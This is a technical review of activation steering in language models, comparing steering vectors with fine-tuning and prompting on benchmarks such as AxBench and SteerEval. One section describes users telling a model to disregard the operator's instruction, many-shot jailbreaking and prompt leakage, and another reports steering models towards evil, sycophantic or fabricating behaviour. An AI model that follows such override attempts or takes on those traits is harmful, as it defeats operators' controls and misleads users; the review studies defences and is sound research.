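| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
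| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered most of the gain in almost every case. They scored lower than full training in 10 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6.9 points, including runs in which Sinii and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other. LoRA was never more than about 3 points behind full training. Where the vectors scored higher than full training, once by 7.9 points, full training had probably fallen short of its best result, because the study tried only a narrow range of training settings.

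The very low starting scores are another reason for caution. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box, and a model that scores 0.6% on grade-school problems is probably failing to follow the format as well as getting the arithmetic wrong. The vectors may therefore have raised scores partly by making the models box their answers.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of what such vectors do, reports average scores on six mathematics tests. With vectors in all layers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.9%, compared with 43.8% after full training. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the scores were 25.8% and 26.4%. The untrained Qwen and Llama models scored 14.3% and 11.7% when they picked each word at random according to its probability, but 24.8% and 21.5% when they always picked the most probable word. For the Llama model, that change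 alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

They also trained vectors in one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector in the last layer raised the score to 29.4%, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about three-quarters of that improvement, so the vector worked much like a one-word prompt. Vectors in the middle layers scored higher, up to 40.1%, and no single word explains their effect.

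Vectors trained on one model often improved a closely related one. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But transfer was unreliable, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-tuned model of the same size worse.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to science, programming and instruction following, using five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first improved a model with reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per layer to make the original model imitate the improved one. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

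Cai and colleagues also found that fixed vectors did much worse, and in some settings failed completely, when the model to be imitated had not come from reinforcement learning and differed more from the original. In those cases, full training did best, followed by LoRA. Fixed vectors also did badly in layers close to the output. Performance there improved when the researchers kept a single direction but let its strength depend on the activation at each token. A version with as many trained parameters but a constant strength did not bring the same improvement. This fits the one-number example above, in which the right shift varied with the activation.

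### Vectors that nobody trained

All of these near-matches with fine-tuning come from vectors or adapters trained by gradient descent to improve the model's answers. A difference in means is the average activation over one set of texts minus the average over another, with no such training. The theory shows that a good shift exists in certain cases, but not that this subtraction will find it.

Cai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that choosing the direction in which activations vary most will always produce a useful steering vector. In their science tasks, this method would have missed the useful directions. The trained vectors had only 1–2% of their squared length in the tenth of directions with the most variation, where a random vector would have 10%. When they confined the vectors to the 30% of directions with the most variation, accuracy hardly improved.

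Very different vectors can also work nearly equally well. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. So a vector's success is weak evidence that it points along the model's own representation of a skill.

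## Benchmark experiments: making a model express a chosen concept

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors on their benchmark AxBench, whose small training sets were mentioned earlier. The task was to make a model work a given concept, such as rental services or C++ syntax, into its answers to unrelated requests. Prompting did best, and vectors computed without training did far worse. Other researchers have since developed better vectors, some of which match or beat prompting on the same benchmark.

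### The test and its score

The concepts in AxBench are labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with descriptions written by language models. They drew four lists of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

Each concept had 144 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 that contained the concept, and Gemma supplied the other 72. Fine-tuning used only the 72 with the concept. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, sometimes with examples, and Wu and colleagues put it before the user's request.

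Wu and colleagues then tested each method on ten new requests per concept. They ran each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength for each concept on five of the requests, and reported the score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning had no such setting to adjust, so this part of the design favoured steering.

GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. It rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the request and whether it was fluent. AxBench combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

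score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An otherwise excellent answer therefore scores 0 if it ignores the concept, and so does an answer that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question. An average score of 0.9 could mean that six answers in ten scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

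In one example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the request was to explain natural selection. The prompted model produced an answer comparing nature to an artist refining a sculpture. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When steered with an SAE feature, the model produced an answer that called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of the attendees. This answer got 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or 1.2 overall.

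Scores on this scale are better than they look because low fluency ratings limit them. *Steer Like the LLM*, which reran part of AxBench, reports average fluency ratings close to 1 for every method, including prompting. An answer with a fluency rating of 1 can't score above 1.5, however good it is otherwise.

### Steering and detection

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The measure is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each model's column in the table averages the scores for its two concept lists.

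| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |

On the 2B model, full fine-tuning scored slightly below prompting, and LoReFT, a version of the representation fine-tuning described earlier, tied with prompting. Prompting's overall lead comes from the 9B model. The averages therefore overstate its advantage over full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tested only on the 2B model and for only 20 concepts.

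Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it changes activations, here at four layers, rather than the model's weights. If we count it as steering, the results no longer divide clearly between steering and the other methods. Apart from prompting, the methods that did reasonably well were all trained on the desired answers, while difference in means and SAE features were not.

Training on the answers was not sufficient, though. The supervised steering vector, a plain vector trained to make the desired answers likely, averaged 0.026. Later work showed that little can be concluded about such vectors from this result.

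Difference in means was slightly better at detection than prompting, which here meant asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept was present. So the same vector could be used to detect a concept about as well as any method tested, but steering with it rarely produced the concept. The gap was even wider for linear probes, which scored 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, instead of relying on its label. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. These results support Yao and colleagues' argument that a measuring rule is different from a displacement.

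The detection test was fairly easy, however. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, so a vector could do well by picking up the words GPT-4o-mini tends to use for a concept.

### How ReFT-r1 learns both tasks

ReFT-r1 trains one vector w, of length one, both to detect a concept and to produce it. At each token, the vector's score is

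sᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

During training, the steering strength m is the average of the k highest scores:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m w

Training then adjusts w to reduce the sum of two terms:

−log p(desired answer) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

Suppose four tokens score 6, 4, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The model then runs with w added at strength 5, and the penalty applies to the remaining score of 1. The first term favours vectors that make the desired answer likely, while the second favours those that respond to only a few tokens, as an SAE feature should. After training, the operator sets the strength by hand, as with any other vector.

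ReFT-r1 was by far the best single-vector method in AxBench. Wu and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering together might be key to progress, but the next round of experiments points to a more mundane explanation for its lead.

### Relabelled SAE features

In AxBench, an SAE feature could fail because it steered the model poorly or because its label was wrong. The other methods avoided the second problem because they used examples or instructions made from the label itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs did poorly partly because automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on its base version, but the test used the instruction-tuned version.

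Jørgensen and Hansen addressed the labels in May 2026. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the tags that each feature predicted best, as measured by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts picked out that have the tag) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that are picked out). They adjusted the score so that rare and common tags were comparable. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

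They tested these features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 20 requests for each pair. On several forums, the average AxBench score was about as high as the LoRA scores in the original study, around 0.6 for this model. Prompting still scored higher. It had also improved, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is easier to follow than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared when they counted only the concept rating. The steered answers lost points mainly for relevance and fluency.

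Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features, whereas AxBench added them with a constant strength. This difference doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because clamping roughly halved Wu and colleagues' SAE score when they tried it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, although Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

The way the features were selected is a better explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen's chosen features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when given the old Neuronpedia labels. They had picked 50 of the clearest matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, while AxBench sampled its concepts at random. So some SAE features steer well, but someone who wants a particular concept may not find a feature that works well for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set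 of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Three ways to get a better vector

Other replies improved the training instead of looking for a ready-made direction. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in a method called RePS, described in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce the vectors in *HyperSteer*. In May 2026, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs presented modules that imitate a prompt in *Steer Like the LLM*. The table compares these methods on the AxBench lists for layer 20 of each model.

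| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompt-imitating modules, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

**RePS.** Earlier methods trained a vector only to make answers with the concept more likely. RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without, and teaches the steered model to prefer the first. For each pair it computes

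Δ = β × (average log-probability of the concept answer) − (average log-probability of the ordinary answer)

and minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The averages are per token, so that long answers have no disadvantage. Suppose β is 1 and the averages are −2 for the concept answer and −1 for the ordinary one. Then Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two averages, Δ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model finds the concept answer especially unlikely.

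The second half of the objective removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer, so the same vector can add a concept or suppress it.

An older preference method, BiPO, penalises answers that are improbable under the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this works against steering, because a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer is bound to be improbable. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on the two smaller models.

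Much of the improvement over AxBench came from varying the steering strength at random during training, which Wu, Yu and colleagues did for the old objective as well as the new one. With this change, a vector trained only to make the desired answers likely scored 0.568 and 0.788 on the lists in the table. Nearly the same method, the supervised steering vector, had scored close to zero in AxBench. That vector had trained at one fixed strength and then had to work at others. Wu and colleagues had also chosen its training settings by how well it detected concepts, not how well it steered. Preference training, the new objective, added between 0.01 and 0.10 to the score, depending on the model and layer.

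On the 2B model, several RePS variants beat prompting. From 9B upwards, none did.

**HyperSteer** trains one network to produce steering vectors on demand, whereas training vectors separately requires new examples and more training for every new concept. The network starts as a copy of the model to be steered, without its last layers. It takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and the main model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector for that combination. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts.

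HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on new requests involving concepts from its training set. On new concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The comparison on new concepts matters more for everyday use, since prompting needs no training for each concept. HyperSteer's scores on new concepts were still higher than those of ReFT-r1 vectors, which were trained for the concepts they were tested on. Its scores on new concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so more data would probably raise them further.

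Much of this success depends on access to the request. A version that received only the instruction, and so used the same vector for every request, scored 0.512 and 0.751 on familiar concepts. Adila and colleagues' theory suggests this should happen, because the best shift depends on the activation it is added to. The drawback is that nobody can tell what the vector means by inspecting it. In effect, the operator still writes a prompt, but gives it to a second language model that steers the first.

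**Prompt-imitating modules.** Heyman and Vandeputte first measured how a successful prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the model on the same answer twice, with and without the prompt, and subtracted the activations at each token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and hardly any on others. For a prompt asking for sycophancy, the effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have become more or less flattering.

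A vector of constant strength can't reproduce this pattern. Their modules therefore calculate a strength for each token from its activation:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

The direction z is fixed for each layer, ReLU(w · h + b) sets the strength for each token, and the operator sets the overall strength with α. The best version has a module in every layer and trains them together to minimise the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations.

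This version scored higher than prompting on both models. Zhengxuan Wu, first author on the AxBench and RePS papers, had written in *On representation steering* in July 2025 that methods acting on representations still lagged behind prompting on the benchmark.

The modules' advantage is less clear in the individual ratings. On the 2B model, the modules raised the concept rating from 0.72 to 1.06, but relevance fell from 1.76 to 1.43. On the 9B model, the concept rating rose from 1.06 to 1.20 and relevance fell from 1.86 to 1.74. The overall score still rose because a harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest rating, which was the concept rating. An operator who cares more about answering the question might prefer the prompt. The modules' strength could also be adjusted to improve the score, while the prompt was fixed, and nobody tested whether a more insistent prompt would have changed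 the ratings in the same way.

Varying the strength by token wasn't always necessary either. With a single layer of the 9B model, a constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.903, compared with 0.900 for a module with token-specific strengths.

Heyman and Vandeputte also used the modules to steer three small models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. At the same level of coherence, the modules brought out these traits slightly more than prompting did on two models and clearly more on the third, where they scored 83.9 against 71.6 on a 100-point scale. Prompting worked better for instructions about format, succeeding 85.7% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 71.9% for the best modules. This is partly because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a module trained for "sections" can't take that number as input.

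Using a prompt and a module together worked better than using either alone. With both, the same model followed 93.1% of the format instructions, with almost no loss of coherence. On Phi-3 mini, the combination raised the rate from 72.5% to 89.8%, with a small loss of coherence. For an operator with access to the activations, adding steering to a good prompt may be more useful than replacing the prompt with steering.

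### Keeping a concept out

Operators often want a model to avoid a subject instead, even when users bring it up. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by reversing the concept rating, so that an answer without the concept scored 2. They rewrote the requests to draw the concept out, then either steered the model with a negative strength or instructed it to avoid the concept.

The instruction won on every model. On the largest, Gemma 3 27B, it scored 1.258 and the RePS vector 1.031.

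The result changed when the user's request explicitly told the model to disregard the operator's instruction. For this test, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 20 concepts that a program could check for, so the concept rating no longer depended on the judge. The table gives scores for an instruction placed before the user's message, which worked better than one placed after it.

| Model | Instruction | RePS vector |
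|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 or 0.518, depending on the layer |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The instruction worked less well on larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger models following instructions better, including those in the user's attack. A vector doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in the user's request can switch it off.

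Another test used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On the 12B model, the vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction at the start. An instruction after the user's message did about as well as the vector, but the model was then liable to reveal the instruction to the user.

Steering did have an advantage against these attacks, but the paper's claim that it is more robust across all models is too strong. On the 2B and 9B models, the vector did better than the instruction at one layer and worse at the other. The attacks were also designed to defeat instructions, so the experiments don't show how well the vector would work against a user who knew about it and asked for the forbidden content in code or in another language. The experiments also didn't include a model specially trained to put the operator's instructions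 above the user's, which would be the natural alternative to steering.

### Obedient models and an unreliable judge

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone choosing a method has no reason to correct for this, because that training is part of what makes prompts useful. But the training limits what we can conclude from AxBench. Mentioning rental equipment is an odd request, but models aren't trained to avoid it. When the requested behaviour conflicts with what a model usually does, prompting may lose its lead, as it did in Zhu and Zhu's tests of refusals and plain-text answers. AxBench also rates only whether a concept appears, so testing finer control requires other benchmarks, such as SteerEval.

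The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. Jørgensen and Hansen collected answers that it rated 0 for the concept even though the concept was visible. A model steered towards Spain wrote its code comments in Spanish. One steered towards cavalry replaced the chicken with a horse in the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat." Another, steered towards training, drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy". Only the cavalry mistake affected the overall score, which would have been 1 instead of 0 if the concept rating had been 1. The other two answers would have scored 0 anyway, because the Spanish one also got 0 for relevance and the house got 0 for fluency.

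Such errors would change the ranking only if they lowered some methods' scores more than others'. This could happen because steering often produces text that is only related to the concept, while a prompted model names it directly. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers. The students gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some of the ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Only a very large bias could explain the gap between 0.165 for SAE features and 0.894 for prompting, but a modest one could account for the 0.045 lead that the prompt-imitating modules have over prompting on the 9B model.

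### Model size

In AxBench, prompting improved by about half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while difference in means did not change and ReFT-r1 got slightly worse. If that continued, steering would fall further behind prompting with each generation of models. A paper published in *Science* in February 2026 seems to contradict this, as it found that larger models were more steerable. It covered 512 concepts and used Recursive Feature Machines, which train a predictor on activations and extract the directions to which it is most sensitive.

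The two findings are compatible, because vectors can work better on a larger model while prompting improves even more. In the RePS experiments, Wu, Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B on the same 100 concepts. The score for a RePS vector rose from 1.230 on the smaller model to 1.269 on the larger one, and the score for prompting rose from 1.486 to 1.547, so prompting's lead grew slightly.

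Comparisons across the smaller models are less reliable. The 2B and 9B lists contain different concepts, so some of prompting's improvement from 2B to 9B may come from an easier list. The tests at 12B and 27B used fewer concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens, six times the earlier limit, so the jump from 9B to 12B is hard to interpret.

The effect of model size on steering also depends on how the vector was made. HyperSteer gained about 0.35 from the larger Gemma 2 model, as much as prompting did. The constant vector trained to imitate a prompt in one layer rose from 0.311 to 0.903, a far larger gain. This may be because these vectors are trained on the model's own response to a prompt, so a model that follows prompts better provides a better training target. Larger vectors and adapters don't always benefit from a larger model. LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.805 on the 2B model's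 layer-20 list but only 0.436 on the 27B model, possibly because Wu, Yu and colleagues couldn't search enough training settings.

All the models in these AxBench experiments are small by current standards, and the original results come from Gemma 2, a model family released in 2024. The best models of late 2026 follow instructions far more reliably and would probably get close to full marks on AxBench with a prompt alone, so steering could not do much better on this task.

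## Experiments on precision: exact wording, graded strength and several traits at once

AxBench measures only whether a concept appears in an answer. Finer control may require a model to use an exact phrase, show a trait to a chosen degree, or combine several traits in one answer. Steering vectors fail almost completely at exact wording. They can adjust the degree of a trait within limits, but they are much worse than fine-tuning at combining several traits.

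### From a general trait to a required word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests exact wording with a benchmark called SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language such as redundancy, each at three levels of specificity. The broadest level requires a general trait, such as enthusiasm. The middle level also specifies the manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest requires a particular string, such as "hooray". The required string is "(i.e.," for redundancy and "self-authored" for a personality that values autonomy.

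For each of the 72 concepts, a language model wrote 105 questions, reworded them so that they wouldn't hint at the concept, and gave each a pair of answers that differed in as few words as possible. The steering methods learned from 70 of these pairs. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength on 5 more questions and tested on the last 30. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean.

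On Gemma 2 9B, Xu and colleagues report that difference in means fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the narrowest. RePS, the preference-trained vector from the AxBench experiments, fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed near 3.0. Averaging the individual scores they list gives slightly higher figures for steering, but the same collapse:

| Model | Method | General trait | Manner | Required string |
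|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| | Instruction and three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| | Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| | Instruction and three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| | Difference in means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
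| | Instruction and three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| | Difference in means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

The scores seem to drop abruptly when the target is a specific string, whereas Xu and colleagues describe control as degrading as targets become finer. Moving from a general trait to a particular manner lowers the vectors' scores by at most 0.3 points, and difference in means even improves on Llama. When the model must produce a specific string, difference in means does no better than no steering, since unsteered Gemma scores 0.07 on the same questions.

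A likely reason is that a fixed vector pushes equally at every token, whereas "hooray" has to appear only once or twice, where it fits. A word that makes up one token in a hundred also contributes little to an average over the whole answer. In the cases Xu and colleagues examined, increasing the strength made the answers worse, and the concept rating often stayed low. Prompting for the word is much easier because the prompt contains it, and the model can copy it from there through attention.

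The choice of judge is odd for this level, because a program could have checked for "hooray" without error. Unfortunately, we can't tell from the scores how often the string appeared. But judge error couldn't plausibly explain the difference between 0.09 and 3.12.

For general traits, the better of the two steering vectors scored higher than a plain instruction on language features and personality in all three models. The gap was largest for personality on Llama, where RePS scored 2.97 and the instruction 2.46, and smallest for personality on Qwen, at 0.02. On sentiment, the instruction scored higher than both vectors on Qwen and Llama, and slightly lower than the better one on Gemma.

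Steering had this advantage partly because it used more information. Each vector was built from 70 pairs of answers, while the instruction only described the trait. When Xu and colleagues added three of the pairs to the prompt, prompting matched steering in one of the seven cases where steering had led and beat it in four. Steering stayed ahead only on language features, on Gemma and Qwen.

These results also help explain prompting's large lead on AxBench. Xu and colleagues point out that AxBench takes its concepts from SAE features, which are often narrow, so it tests steering on the kind of concept where steering is weakest.

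### Steering strength as a dial

The most intuitive argument for steering as a precise tool is probably that changing a steering strength from 1 to 1.1 is much easier than writing an instruction that means "a tenth more formal". This argument depends on whether the behaviour changes by a corresponding amount.

Xu and colleagues tested personality and language features at a range of strengths on Qwen 2.5 7B. The concept rating tended to rise with strength, but beyond a point the answers became less relevant and less fluent, so the overall score peaked at moderate strengths. This pattern was clearest for general traits and less consistent for particular manners and required strings, where the gains were also smaller.

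Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve describes the effect of strength more exactly, though it held only up to a strength of about 1.5 or 3. In the worked case with no examples in the prompt, the model gives the persona's answer 0.25%, 1.8%, 12% and 50% of the time at strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first unit of strength raises that rate by less than 2 percentage points, while the third raises it by 38.

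Adding examples to a prompt moves a model along a similar curve, so someone who can only send text can also adjust the strength, though only by whole examples. A more natural comparison would be with adverbs, as in "slightly enthusiastic" or "extremely enthusiastic", but neither set of experiments includes it.

Both studies also report averages, which can hide how much individual answers vary. A mean concept rating of 2 out of 4 could come from answers that are all moderately enthusiastic, or from a model that is very enthusiastic half the time and flat the other half. Only the first would give an operator control over the degree of enthusiasm. Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no questions can't distinguish the two cases, because a single yes-or-no answer has no degrees.

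The useful range of strengths has an upper limit because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer reads it, so the direction of the activation matters more than its length. With the activation (2, 2) and the vector (3, −1) from the first section, a strength of 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), which still partly reflects the original activation. A strength of 100 gives (302, −98), which points almost exactly along the vector. Nearly any other starting activation would end up pointing the same way, so the text the model is reading no longer makes much difference.

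In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied single coordinates of an attention head's output by factors from 10 to 100,000. As the factor grew, the model's next-token predictions settled into a fixed pattern, and different coordinates led to different patterns.

A more troubling result is that a single vector can be trained to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, as Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Increasing this vector's strength replaces one behaviour with another instead of intensifying it.

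Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the experiment shows that a network can respond to a direction this way, not that it usually does. Hewitt rejects the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, arguing that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. That is a good answer to people who treat "more strength means more of the concept" as a law. For an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the smooth curves in Bigelow and colleagues' data are more relevant evidence, but only for the strengths and personas they tested.

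### Several traits at once

An operator who wants answers in archaic language and in bullet points can add the steering vectors for the two traits. If concepts were independent directions, the sum would produce both traits. Hewitt also found a counterexample to this, by training two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. When sums of ordinary vectors fail, it is usually because one or both traits don't appear.

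Fine-tuning handles combinations of behaviours better than steering. Researchers can train a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour and add their weight changes together, and the merged model often shows all the behaviours. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tried to bring this advantage to steering by calculating steering vectors from adapters.

With two adapters, the merged model computes with the weights

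W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where s₁ and s₂ set how far each adapter is switched on. The activation at any later point now depends on s₁ and s₂, so one can work out how fast it starts to change as s₁ rises from zero. This derivative has as many entries as the activation and can serve as a steering vector. It varies with the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get v₁, do the same for v₂, and steer with

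h′ = h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂

This leaves out the interaction between adapters. Take the one-number layer from the theory section, which outputs h², and suppose one adapter raises W_g from 1 to 1.1 and the other raises W_u from 1 to 1.2. With both on, the output for h = 2 is 4 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 5.28. The derivatives there are 0.4 and 0.8, so steering gives 4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 5.2, which misses the 0.08 that comes from the interaction.

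Averaging over inputs adds a larger error. For h = 1 the derivatives are 0.1 and 0.2, so a single vector for both inputs uses the averages, 0.25 and 0.5. Steering then gives 4.75 for h = 2, which is too low, and 1.75 for h = 1, compared with 1.32 from the merged adapters.

Kunda and colleagues prove limits on both errors. The limit on the first grows with the square of the strengths, and both are small if the derivatives change little as the strengths and the input change. They therefore designed a way of merging adapters, HeRD-Merging, that keeps these changes small. For two adapters, it adds a correction to the weights:

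s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

The correction vanishes when either adapter is off. Training first adjusts the matrix R so that the merged model multiplies the adapters' effects on each word's probability. If one adapter doubles a word's probability and the other triples it, the merged model should make it six times the original, before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A second stage sets η, which balances this match against the size of the errors. The correction has zero slope at zero strength, so a plain derivative would miss it. Kunda and colleagues therefore use a more general version of the formula that includes it.

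They tested the method on three behaviours: explaining everything through an overcomplicated analogy, answering in bullet points, and using exaggeratedly sophisticated, archaic language. GPT-5.5 rewrote about 10,000 conversations in each style as training data. Three models then produced 100 answers for each of the eight on/off combinations of the behaviours, and trained classifiers identified which behaviours were present. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed a behaviour when it was switched on, alone or with others.

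| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters, HeRD | 74.8 | 94.4 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| Merged adapters, plain sum | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| First-order steering, HeRD | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| First-order steering, plain sum | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| Difference in means | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |

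Linear-AcT had the best average score of the five older steering methods. It shifts and rescales each coordinate so that its values resemble those in the desired examples. First-order steering beat it by 16 points, mostly because of its large lead on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it averaged 64.7% and the best older method 25.4%. The figures were 42.5% and 39.2% on Mistral 7B, and 32.0% and 31.3% on Gemma 4 E2B. The Gemma model used an analogy in only 0.5% of the answers that should have had one.

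Merged adapters did far better than any form of steering, but the comparison is uneven because the adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one. Kunda and colleagues limited the vectors this way because the older steering methods garble a model's output when they act in too many layers.

The averages also mix single behaviours with combinations, so they don't show how much worse a method does when a second or third trait is added. A method that fails at analogies on their own will also seem bad at combining them with other traits. The classifiers don't check whether an answer makes sense either.

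First-order steering requires training an adapter for every behaviour, and merging those same adapters gives better results. The main results also omit an obvious baseline, a prompt that asks for all three styles. Instructions did well at every level in SteerEval, so a prompt would probably be hard to beat on bullet points.

### Steering fewer numbers

A steering vector changes thousands of coordinates at once. If some of them help and others do harm, changing only the useful ones should give cleaner control. Feng and colleagues tested this on attention heads and MLPs.

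Their starting point is that a matrix multiplication is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Changing one coordinate xᵢ therefore changes how much column wᵢ contributes to the result. Feng and colleagues first tested this by steering a single attention head in Llama 2 7B on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The unsteered model got 70.5% right. Steering all 128 coordinates of the head with SADI, an existing method, raised this to 73.7%, and steering only coordinate 84 raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful coordinates together did better still, but accuracy fell when they added two harmful ones.

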